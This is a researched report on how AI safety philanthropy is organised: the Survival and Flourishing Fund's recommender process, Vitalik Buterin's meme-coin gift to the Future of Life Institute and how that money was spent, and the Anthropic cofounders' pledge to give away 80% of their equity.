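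The extra tracks change what SFF funds. The Fairness Track gave a small amount of money to people outside the usual circle, while the Freedom Track gave much more, mostly to organisations already known in the AI safety field.

### Who the recommenders were

SFF publishes the names and tracks, but not the employers, of recommenders who agree to it. Nine of the twelve agreed in 2025. The table below sorts them using their public biographies, SFF's grant lists and anything they have said about effective altruism.

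"Rationalist" means the person leads or helps govern a rationalist organisation. "Linked" means a documented tie to an effective altruist event or to an institute Tallinn helped found. "Outside" means a career based mainly elsewhere.

| Recommender | Track | Work in 2025 | SFF grants to own organisation, 2024–25 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Main | Chief executive of MIRI | $1.66 million | Rationalist |
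| Nate Soares | Main | President of MIRI | Same grants | Rationalist |
| Nathan Labenz | Main | Podcast host and entrepreneur | None known | Linked |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Main | Runs an AI programme at Cambridge | $280,000 | Linked |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Fairness | Philosopher at Carnegie Mellon | None known | Outside |
| Bálint Gyevnár | Fairness | Researcher at Carnegie Mellon | None known | Outside |
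| Irene Solaiman | Fairness | Head of policy at Hugging Face | None known | Outside |
| Nell Watson | Freedom | AI ethicist, founder of EthicsNet | $80,000 | Outside |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Freedom | Blogger, founder of Balsa Research | $33,000 | Rationalist |
| Three anonymous people | Two Main, one Freedom | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these codes are debatable. Labenz counts as linked because he interviewed Tallinn at an effective altruism conference in 2018. He also hosted Mowshowitz on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, but podcast hosts interview many people. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, so his tie is to Tallinn more than to the movement. Mowshowitz sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, and anonymous donors pay for his writing,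 so the source of his income is partly unknown.

None of the nine was working for an organisation with effective altruism in its name. The 2024 list was closer to the movement, since it included Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers service 80,000 Hours. It also included Scott Alexander, the blogger who has called SFF EA-aligned.

Rationalists had more influence in 2025. At least two of the Main Track's six recommenders led MIRI, and at least one of the Freedom Track's three was a rationalist. All three Fairness Track recommenders came from outside that community, and two of them, Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, have argued together that AI safety should cover much more than the risk of extinction. But the Fairness Track had about 5% of the money.

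The table also shows that five of the nine lead or founded organisations that had received SFF money in that round or the one before. They did not necessarily fund themselves. If SFF still has the conflict rule that Mowshowitz described in 2021, Bourgon and Soares had to stay out of the decision on MIRI, which might be why the Main Track gave it only $46,000. Under the same rule, the $33,000 for Mowshowitz's own organisation, which works on American shipping law, must have come from his two colleagues on the 2024 Freedom Track. Even so, people who fund one another's work and expect to meet again on the next panel have some reason to be generous, and a recusal rule can't easily prevent this.

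### Mowshowitz on effective altruism and social pressure

Mowshowitz is a useful witness because he has seen the process several times and is openly critical of effective altruism. After his first round, in 2021, he wrote that neither he nor the person who ran SFF was an effective altruist, and that the fund had no formal connection with the movement. He still thought the movement had largely captured the round. Most of the $9.6 million went to organisations whose applications carried explicit effective altruist branding, though his count includes Lightcone, which is better described as rationalist.

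He didn't think anyone had rigged anything. By his account, the other recommenders were conscientious and willing to listen, but most reasoned like effective altruists, whatever they called themselves, and only one shared many of his doubts. Nobody had time to look properly at every applicant, so recommenders relied on impressions they already had. Applicants had a large advantage if a recommender, or a recommender's friend, knew them. They also did better if they fitted a familiar category, avoided anyone with a bad reputation and gave nobody cause to complain.

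The recommenders were also under some pressure not to stray too far from one another, since anyone who did risked a smaller budget and not being invited back. Mowshowitz believed that everybody, himself included, had mostly resisted the temptation to play strategically, but even someone who takes the process seriously can hesitate to champion something that will embarrass them.

In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find enough good applicants for the money, but by 2024 there were more than he could hope to fund, and the lack of time had got worse. He deliberately favoured groups that other donors would find hard to understand. He was most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive piece of work himself. He asks himself whether this creates a problem of insiders against outsiders and answers, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct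 for it but doubts that he did enough.

One outsider's experience fits this, though it is only a single account. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Clark (2026) describes applying with a plan for a local server on which people could shut an AI down. She says the system nearly lost her three times before any recommender saw the proposal.

He complains that the Freedom Track cut its three members off from everybody else in 2024, so he could compare notes with only two people. That was inefficient, but it may also have been the track's main advantage, since recommenders who can't hear the larger group's opinion of an applicant can't easily copy it. On the 2021 panel, by contrast, six people discussed everything together, and one or two dissenters failed to get their worries across.

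### The 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. The main round was to give $10–20 million through the Main Track and $2–4 million through each of the other two tracks, with results in September. Three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", worth $2–4 million each, were to follow by the end of November. Human self-enhancement includes research on making people more intelligent so that they can keep up with AI. Neither set of results seems to be public as of early December.

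The theme rounds aim at causes that earlier rounds may have neglected, and they have their own recommenders, whom SFF said it would choose for their expertise. These rounds could make Tallinn's philanthropy much broader, but they probably won't add much to the variety of opinion within AI safety, because the climate and animal specialists don't evaluate the main round's applications.

Recommenders in the main round had about 200 applications to consider, up from about 120 in 2025, and SFF expected each to spend 30 hours on the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes that he has sometimes spent several times as long, and that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once. SFF's staff, replying to Stein-Perlman, said that recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50, and could divide up the closer reading. Even so, recommenders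 had so little time for each applicant that reputation is bound to matter.

Stein-Perlman thinks that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Some of his criticisms concern buggy software and poorly chosen recommenders. Acting on others would make SFF less independent. He wants recommenders to have the information that professional grantmakers hold, and to pay more attention to whether their grants merely replace money that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, would have given anyway. That is sensible if the aim is to achieve more with each dollar. But a recommender who relies on Coefficient Giving's information will tend to inherit its mistakes, and Good Ventures' choices still determine the options of a recommender who funds only what it won't.

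He also reports that SFF had recently adopted confusing eligibility rules, some of them meant to stop "advocacy" from taking up a large share of the grants. The restriction is strange for a fund whose donor publicly campaigns for a moratorium on training new models, though SFF may have legal or practical reasons for it. Such a rule narrows the recommenders' options before they apply their own judgement.

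The S-process is now spreading to other donors. In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, an SFF grantee, launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the same method. The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, and Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* confirms that those grants are now decided. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join, choose which evaluators to follow and bring in others. Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their advice, and they can ignore applications outside their field. Mowshowitz agreed to be an evaluator, partly because he expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Those donors could use the platform to get advice from people SFF has never consulted, but some of SFF's own recommenders are already on it.

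## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation and the Future of Life Institute

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, made his biggest gift to AI safety when he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a joke cryptocurrency that he thought would sell for at most $25 million. It sold for roughly $500 million. Buterin considered himself an effective altruist at the time, but he now disagrees with much of what FLI does. Unlike Tallinn, who can overrule the people who distribute his money, Buterin cannot overrule FLI's five directors, who decide how to spend the gift. Tallinn is one of those directors.

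### An unwanted fortune

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble. Its founder, known by the alias Ryoshi, created it in August 2020 and gave half of all the coins to Buterin. Ryoshi claimed that the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*). Buterin hadn't asked for the coins. He thought the creators wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*).

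By the spring of 2021 the coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the price collapsed. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read him a 78-digit number kept in his closet, which he added to another 78-digit number written on a sheet in his backpack. He then sold what he could for ether and gave about $50 million to GiveWell.

Buterin still had an enormous number of Shiba Inu coins. He gave one batch to CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID fund organised by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal, and a similar batch to FLI. FLI had shown him a plan covering risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and projects to promote peace and help people work out what is true. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he burned the rest, meaning he put them permanently out of anyone's reach.

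### Why $25 million, $500 million and $665.8 million are all in circulation

The largest figure, $665,882,523, is the accounting value FLI recorded for non-cash gifts in 2021, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes charities' tax filings. A charity records a gift at its market value when it receives it, so FLI had to multiply the number of coins by their price at the time.

That method works badly for a coin with few buyers. Suppose someone owns 1,000 coins and the most recent sale was at $1 a coin. On paper the holding is worth $1,000. But if buyers want only 100 coins at $1 and another 100 at 50 cents, the owner can raise only $150 and cannot sell the other 800 coins.

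Buterin guessed $10–25 million because, as he told 80,000 Hours, the coins could have lost 90% of their value the next day. He also expected CryptoRelief to raise no more than $25 million from its share. When he announced the Indian donation, nominally worth $1.2 billion, the coin's price fell by a third. The head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that the market couldn't absorb 50 trillion coins and that the fund should sell slowly.

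There were far more buyers than Buterin expected. CryptoRelief raised $470 million, and Buterin puts FLI's proceeds at roughly $500 million. FLI's tax filing supports his figure. It lists a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would leave about $542 million of the gift's original value, though some of that may still have been in unsold coins at the end of the year.

Even $500 million overstates what FLI could use. The often-quoted $665 million values the coins at a price at which FLI never sold them, and FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show another $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. After both years' losses, about $390 million of the original $665.8 million was left to spend.

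### Did effective altruists persuade him?

According to a story on the effective altruism movement's online forum, its members got Buterin to donate the coins. The person who wrote the fullest version had no connection with anyone involved, so comments from participants are better evidence. One participant wrote that several people from private Facebook groups about investing and effective altruism had contacted Buterin directly and also approached people closer to him. He donated less than two days after their discussion began. The same participant was unsure how much they had influenced him, and another said only that they might have had some influence.

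Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he acted "very hastily" because of India's COVID wave, which was killing more than 4,000 people a day, and because he expected the cryptocurrency bubble to burst. He didn't mention anyone lobbying him, though the timing is suggestive.

The campaign is an even weaker explanation for the FLI gift. Hudson Jameson, a well-known figure in the Ethereum community, posted a list of the donations on Twitter at the time. It included GiveWell, the Indian fund, MIRI and the Charter Cities Institute, but not FLI. FLI disclosed the size of its share in a European Union transparency filing in 2023, but few people noticed until *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported it. The only approach on FLI's behalf that Buterin has described came from FLI itself, which showed him its plan.

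The movement's longer-term influence on him is much clearer. Buterin says he absorbed effective altruism by reading LessWrong, GiveWell and Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's old blog. When he received the coins, he "fully identified as EA" and defended the movement against its critics on Twitter. Effective altruists probably helped make him someone who would give such a windfall away, whether or not their messages reached him that week.

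### An online effective altruist

Buterin distinguishes the effective altruism he learned on the internet from the version he later found among people who practise it together, especially in Berkeley. As he understood it, the online version meant buying bed nets, staying out of party politics and distrusting anyone who breaks ordinary moral rules for the greater good. He thinks Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder who spent heavily on political donations, did the opposite. Berkeley's effective altruists also focus much more on AI. In 2024 he said he still believed in the "milder internet version".

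Buterin was talking to an organisation in the movement and may have been polite, but his donations fit what he said. He described them as a broad spread of gifts, with the largest share going to global public health, and called this "a very internet EA take, but definitely not a Berkeley take".

| Recipient in May 2021 | Most that Buterin expected | Approximate amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | $54 million | $54 million |
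| CryptoRelief | $25 million | $470 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $25 million | $500 million |
| MIRI and the Charter Cities Institute | $6 million | $6 million |

The gifts to GiveWell, MIRI and the Charter Cities Institute were in ether, which was easy to sell, so there was little doubt about their value. (The GiveWell gift is listed as $54 million on the EA Forum's *Vitalik Buterin* page and as $50 million in Malwa's article.) FLI received nearly half of the money in the table, but it would have received less than a quarter if its Shiba Inu coins had sold for what Buterin expected. He became one of the largest donors to AI safety mainly because buyers paid far more for those coins than he thought they would.

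The table leaves out the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing. Buterin gave it other meme coins with a nominal value of about $330 million, but it is unclear how much they sold for. Fortune (2022) reported that he also gave $5 million in ether to Ukrainian relief after the 2022 Russian invasion, and that the recipients publicised the donations because he hadn't.

Buterin describes his approach to charity, partly as a joke, as half-heartedly following every philosophy that seems sane, and he distrusts anyone who is very confident of having found the best cause. This sets him apart from the main AI safety donors. Tallinn has put most of his giving into one cause, and Coefficient Giving compares causes to put more money into the best ones.

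Buterin's views on AI are just as mixed. In 2024 he put the chance of AI causing an outcome as bad as extinction at 8% or 9%. He wanted to reduce that risk by speeding up technology that protects people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters, fast vaccine production and software without security holes. He was open to slowing some kinds of AI later, but worried that enforcing a pause would take something close to a world government, and that all kinds of people would then try to seize it.

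### FLI before Buterin

Tallinn founded FLI with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum. Tegmark is FLI's president and Aguirre its executive director. The founders didn't need effective altruism to bring them together or interest them in AI risk, though Tallinn was already involved in effective altruist circles.

The first big backer of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Elon Musk, was also an outsider. He provided the initial money for what FLI's *Finances* page calls the first academic grant programme in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has given FLI $1.9 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about half a million. These were significant sums for FLI in its early years, as its contributions from 2014 to 2020 came to only $13.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects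 its tax filings. In 2020 it raised less than $500,000 and paid no salaries.

Buterin's gift was worth, on paper, about fifty times everything FLI had raised until then. Coefficient Giving's contribution was about 0.3% of the size of his. This matters because political opponents of AI regulation now treat FLI as part of Dustin Moskovitz's network. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes, and calls deceptive, a New York Post article about a report from a group called the Bull Moose Project. The report places Coefficient Giving at the centre of a tight network of donors and lists FLI among the organisations they have funded. FLI has taken money from Coefficient Giving but hasn't depended on it since 2021.

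FLI's leaders have ties to the movement. Tegmark posted FLI's official statement on the Effective Altruism Forum about a controversial grant proposal it had rejected from the foundation of the Swedish newspaper Nya Dagbladet, which suggests that FLI cared about the movement's opinion. But he began by explaining what FLI was "for those of you unfamiliar" with it, which suggests that he didn't see the forum's readers as colleagues. FLI also used the forum to recruit for the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which fund research on preventing AI from causing extinction.

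FLI presents itself as independent of its donors and of the AI industry. It takes no money from governments or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic as one of those companies. This policy is stricter than that of many AI safety groups, but FLI still has a tie to Anthropic through Tallinn, who has served on its board since it began and holds most of his wealth in Anthropic shares. FLI says that he has donated in the past, has one vote of five and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

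### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) latest tax filing might make it look as if FLI had spent Buterin's gift. The figures below come from its tax filings and, for 2025, its *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
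| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

Grants accounted for $372.7 million, nearly all of the 2022 spending, and went mostly to bodies that would hold the money for later. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and nonprofits that mainly manage assets. He called this routine for an organisation with so much money.

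The largest identifiable transfer was $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation (separate from Lightcone Infrastructure), which FLI's leaders set up that year. Siviq, another site that reproduces tax filings, lists the foundation's 2022 board as Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. According to the filing, only one of the four was independent, and the president and treasurer were related. The foundation had no employees and made one grant that year, $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it set up a donor-advised fund whose spending it "closely advises and monitors".

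FLI also gave $25 million to start the Future of Life Foundation, which planned to launch three to five new organisations a year. That still leaves a lot of money unaccounted for. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a database entry drawn from tax filings, lists about $207 million in total grants from 2022 onward, but FLI gave away at least $165 million more than that in 2022 alone. The donor-advised fund that Cumming mentioned probably accounts for most of the difference. If so, outsiders can't reliably trace that money to the groups that eventually receive it.

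FLI now gets the money back as needed. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, which was 99% of FLI's income that year. Kindora lists a grant of $21.05 million, under an unreliable date, that almost exactly matches FLI's contributions for 2024. These payments aren't new donations, so the growth in FLI's income since 2023 doesn't mean that it has found new supporters.

The arrangement gives FLI unusual security. By the end of 2022, the Lightcone Foundation had put most of its $147.7 million into publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies. If the foundation's investments are still similar, a fall in the price of ether or Anthropic shares wouldn't hurt FLI much. FLI can also risk offending any donor, including Buterin.

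### What FLI funds

FLI funds a wider range of work than most AI safety funders. It has given $8.3 million over several grants to Improve the News, a project Tegmark founded to help readers compare coverage of the same events. It has also funded university research on the consequences of nuclear war, and has given $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risk and $1.5 million in general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

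Most effective altruists would be surprised that FLI funded biodiversity conservation. It gave $1.1 million to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation platform, and later another $169,000 to the organisation itself, whose board includes Aguirre. He and Tegmark may be right about the value of these projects, and FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, but a donor with no connection to either man would probably not have found the projects.

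Some of FLI's grants go to effective altruist networks. It has given $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy, and about $162,000 to Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship programme. FLI has put far more into its sister organisations and its leaders' projects.

FLI is best known for advocacy. Its 2023 open letter, which Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, called for a pause in advanced AI research. Its lobbyists helped get rules on general-purpose models into the European Union's AI Act, and it has asked governments to license AI development. In 2023 it spent $180,000 lobbying the US Congress, well below the $1 million a year that Cumming said it could legally spend.

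Besides lobbying, FLI spends money on changing public opinion. It spent about $210,000 on advertising and promotion in 2021. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than on its staff. Grants were still its largest expense that year, at $26.7 million, though some of them pay for other groups' advocacy.

Critics such as Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, object that licensing and limits on open models could protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. Cumming replied that FLI's efforts were tiny compared with what large technology companies spend on opposing regulation. Both could be true, since a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its rivals more.

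### Buterin objects

In March 2026 Buterin described his disagreements with FLI on X, after raising them with the institute privately on "several occasions". He wrote that FLI had gone through "an internal pivot" and now relied mainly on cultural and political action, which wasn't the approach he had chosen to support. As he understood FLI's reasoning, artificial general intelligence was coming quickly and somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets.

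Buterin worried that FLI's approach could lead to authoritarian results, and gave biological weapons as an example. FLI's main idea, he wrote, was to build restrictions into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile", because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or retrain it to remove them. He expected people who rely on such restrictions to want to ban open models, which anyone can alter, and then to favour letting one trusted company dominate AI and stopping everyone else from catching up.

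He also argued that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies can be a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as his example.

The argument about fragility is strong, since people regularly get around models' safeguards. The claim that this would lead to a single dominant company is more speculative. FLI has campaigned against the leading AI companies and refuses their money, so it would be unlikely to support any of them. Buterin welcomed its research on preventing AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human AI declaration" that brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians. Still, controls strict enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI would need a powerful enforcer, and he had been worried about that since at least 2024.

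FLI's apparent change of course was partly a matter of degree. Its tax filing for 2021 already listed policy advocacy among its activities, and that year it gave $120,000 to a group working on the EU's AI Act. Buterin could have known that he was funding an organisation with political aims. But he chose FLI in a hurry, based on a plan that covered several kinds of risk, and expected it to receive at most $25 million. With twenty times that amount, FLI could afford public campaigns on a scale that neither side had much reason to discuss in May 2021.

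FLI did not immediately respond to Malwa's questions. On its finance page, which now includes figures from an audit completed in June 2026, FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It also credits his money with guaranteeing its independence. That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects a cryptocurrency billionaire of directing AI policy. It also means that FLI has no obligation to Buterin beyond listening to his views.

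Tallinn has had more influence over Buterin's donation than Buterin has. Tallinn sits on FLI's board and was on the Lightcone Foundation's when it received its share of the money. In late 2023 he said on a podcast that safety research wouldn't be ready in time, so he would concentrate on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists. This is close to the change of direction that Buterin complains about. Tallinn is only one of five directors, and there is no evidence that he caused the change. Still, anyone counting him and Buterin as two independent sources of AI safety funding should take into account that Tallinn helps to govern Buterin's donation as well as his own money.

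CryptoRelief, which received the Indian half of the donation, spent more than half of its $470 million on India's COVID response and medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a programme Buterin runs that funds open-source work on airborne disease. Balvi pays for better masks, air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and research on long COVID, which are the kind of defensive technologies he would like AI safety donors to support. Buterin could therefore steer some of the Indian money, whereas FLI's directors controlled everything he gave to FLI.

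## The Anthropic cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth

Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the share price of December 3, 2026, that comes to about $161 billion, roughly ninety times the higher of the two estimates of what philanthropists will give to AI safety in 2026. The pledge is far larger than Buterin's gift to FLI, but the cofounders still own nearly all of the shares they promised, whereas Buterin gave his coins outright and has had no say over them since.

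Of the seven cofounders, Dario and Daniela Amodei have close ties to effective altruism, and Jack Clark has weaker ones. Little or no public evidence shows such ties for the other four, who own more than half of the pledged shares. News reports still tend to describe the cofounders as a group with close ties to the movement.

### What the seven have promised

The cofounders made the pledge some time before it became widely known. Holden Karnofsky had already mentioned that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had pledged 80% of her equity. The first public sign that all seven cofounders had made the pledge came in December 2024, in *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's video of them discussing the company's history. One of them mentioned "the 80% pledge thing" and recalled that everybody had thought it obvious. Another said that none of them had wanted to found a company, but that they had felt it was their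 duty and had made the pledge for the same reason. Neither explained what the 80% was a share of.

Amodei was more explicit in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, where he wrote that all the cofounders had pledged "to donate 80% of our wealth". He presented the pledge as a response to inequality. He worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent it. As examples of giving that works, he named the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV. Effective altruists admire both, but so do many people outside the movement. The pledge does not commit the cofounders to funding AI safety.

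The formal wording came in October, when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), each cofounder has promised 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", which is slightly narrower than 80% of their wealth. The difference is small for now, because the cofounders own little else of comparable value. It could matter later if a cofounder sells shares and invests the money elsewhere, since the pledge doesn't clearly cover the proceeds.

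Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic, in the same filing, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and warns that they aren't legally binding. The cofounders haven't decided when to give, how much to give at a time or who should get it. Companies write such documents to avoid promising investors anything they can't guarantee, so the wording is poor evidence of what the cofounders intend. But it contradicts a 2024 rumour that they had already set the shares aside, at least if that meant giving up the right to take them back.

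The pledge also doesn't specify what counts as giving. A cofounder could fulfill it by moving shares into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets each year and sets no annual minimum for donor-advised funds. All seven cofounders could therefore fulfill the pledge years before working charities received most of the money.

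### What the pledge is worth

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to Canelakes. Trading opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The following week, the price fell as low as $73.85 amid a wider fall in technology shares, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By December 3, it had recovered to $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

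*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the listing price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the pledge at $112 billion. If 80% of the cofounders' shares were worth $112 billion, all of them were worth $140 billion, or a little over 9% of the company. The share counts in the filing give the same total. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists between 232 million and 244 million shares for each cofounder. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, worth $140 billion at $83 each.

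| Date in 2026 | Basis | All seven stakes | 80% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion each | $26 billion | $21 billion |
| February | $380 billion company valuation | $48 billion | $38 billion |
| May–June | $58.90 a share, the last private price | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| November 18 | $83 a share, the listing price | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| Late November | $73.85 a share, the low | $124 billion | $100 billion |
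| December 3 | $119.68 a share | $202 billion | $161 billion |

The first figure comes from Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. The second comes from Transformer, which used a Forbes estimate that each cofounder held 1.8% of the company. By the autumn each held about 1.4%. New shares issued in the meantime account for some of the difference, but Forbes may also have overestimated their stakes, so $38 billion was probably too high even in February.

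The latest figure assumes that all seven cofounders kept all their shares, although Anthropic's October filing named them as sellers in the listing and left the number of shares blank. The figure also counts some stock options at the full share price, although the cofounders must pay to exercise them. This makes little difference because the options are only about 1% of the total.

The price matters much more. Its rise alone added about $60 billion to the pledge's value between the low in late November and December 3. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, by Pollard's count. A charity budgeting around the pledge would have had to revise its plan twice in two weeks.

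(The $156 billion that many reports give for Anthropic's charitable commitments doesn't include the cofounders' pledge. It covers the company's own gift of shares, the shares its employees have pledged and the company's match for those, for which the cofounders are reportedly not eligible.)

### Giving up the shares but keeping the votes

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. The cofounders have set up their own company, the Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Sataua notes that a cofounder can remain a member of the LLC after giving away up to 98% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing.

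The cofounders' control isn't complete, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. The arrangement also benefits charities, because founders who lose votes when they part with shares have a reason to delay giving, and Anthropic's cofounders have removed that reason. However, they would still be running the company after giving away everything they have promised.

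### What ties each cofounder has to the movement

Many articles include Benjamin Mann as an eighth cofounder. Transformer calls him one, and Anthropic acknowledges that people often do, but Lichtenberg explains that the company's filing specifically excludes him from the term. Mann isn't a member of the Founder LLC, and the ownership table doesn't list his stake. In 2019 he wrote a blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which would be the clearest such statement from any cofounder if he were one of the seven. The post is good evidence about Anthropic's early culture, but it doesn't show that the people who made the 80% pledge are effective altruists.

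| Cofounder | Role at Anthropic | 80% of stake, December 3 | Documented tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | $23.0 billion | Strong: GiveWell donor by 2010, Giving What We Can pledge, former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | President | $23.1 billion | Strong: married to Holden Karnofsky, reported GiveWell board role |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | $23.2 billion | Moderate: Giving What We Can pledge |
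| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | $23.2 billion | Weak: early interest in comparing charities |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | $23.4 billion | None documented |
| Christopher Olah | Leads interpretability research | $23.3 billion | None documented beyond a podcast appearance |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | $22.2 billion | None documented |

**Dario Amodei** was giving to charity on effective altruist lines before the movement had a name. In June 2010, when he was a graduate student, GiveWell published a guest post by him about how he had chosen where to donate for 2009. The post mentions $10,000 for GiveWell, probably well over a tenth of his income at the time. He later became a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which, like GiveWell, was one of Karnofsky's organisations. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million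 to OpenAI, where Amodei was working. It disclosed that he was an adviser and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

**Daniela Amodei** is the closest of the seven to the movement's institutions, mostly through her marriage to Karnofsky. People who have read GiveWell's published board records report that she has been an active board member and has handled its chief executive's evaluation. She took a different route from her husband. In the cofounders' video, she says she worked in nonprofits and international development, then joined the payments company Stripe to gain skills, expecting to return to helping poor people. She considered public health before choosing OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

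Her 80% is worth about $23 billion, nearly three times the total Coefficient Giving has directed. If the couple decide together how to give it away, Karnofsky, who built the field's dominant funder, could help direct a much larger sum.

**Jack Clark** has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Transformer reports that only one other cofounder, Dario Amodei, has done so. Nothing else in Clark's background suggests that effective altruism led him to AI. He was a technology journalist, and reading research papers convinced him that something important was happening. In the video, a cofounder who is clearly Clark says he asked his employer to make him a full-time AI reporter and double his salary, expecting a refusal, and resigned the next morning. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put his fortune at $23.3 billion shortly after the listing.

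Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei talked about charity well before Amodei wrote his blog post. As doctoral students, they shared a car to an event run by the foundation that funded their fellowships, and Pollard reports that they spent the ride discussing "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That is close to a definition of effective altruism. The conversation shows an interest in the idea, but it wasn't about the movement, and Kaplan went on to become a physics professor rather than a professional philanthropist.

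There is plenty of evidence connecting **Tom Brown**, **Christopher Olah** and **Sam McCandlish** to AI safety, but almost none connecting them to effective altruism. One cofounder, apparently Brown, recalls wanting to help with AI safety in 2016 and asking around for advice. Some people told him he would need to be very good at decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, which was then a speciality of Yudkowsky's research institute. He ignored them and joined OpenAI as an engineer. Olah met Dario Amodei and Kaplan at 19, on his first visit to the Bay Area. He later sat next to Amodei at Google, where they worked together on an early paper about AI safety problems. He has been a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has also hosted plenty of people outside the movement. Kaplan says he helped recruit McCandlish to the group.

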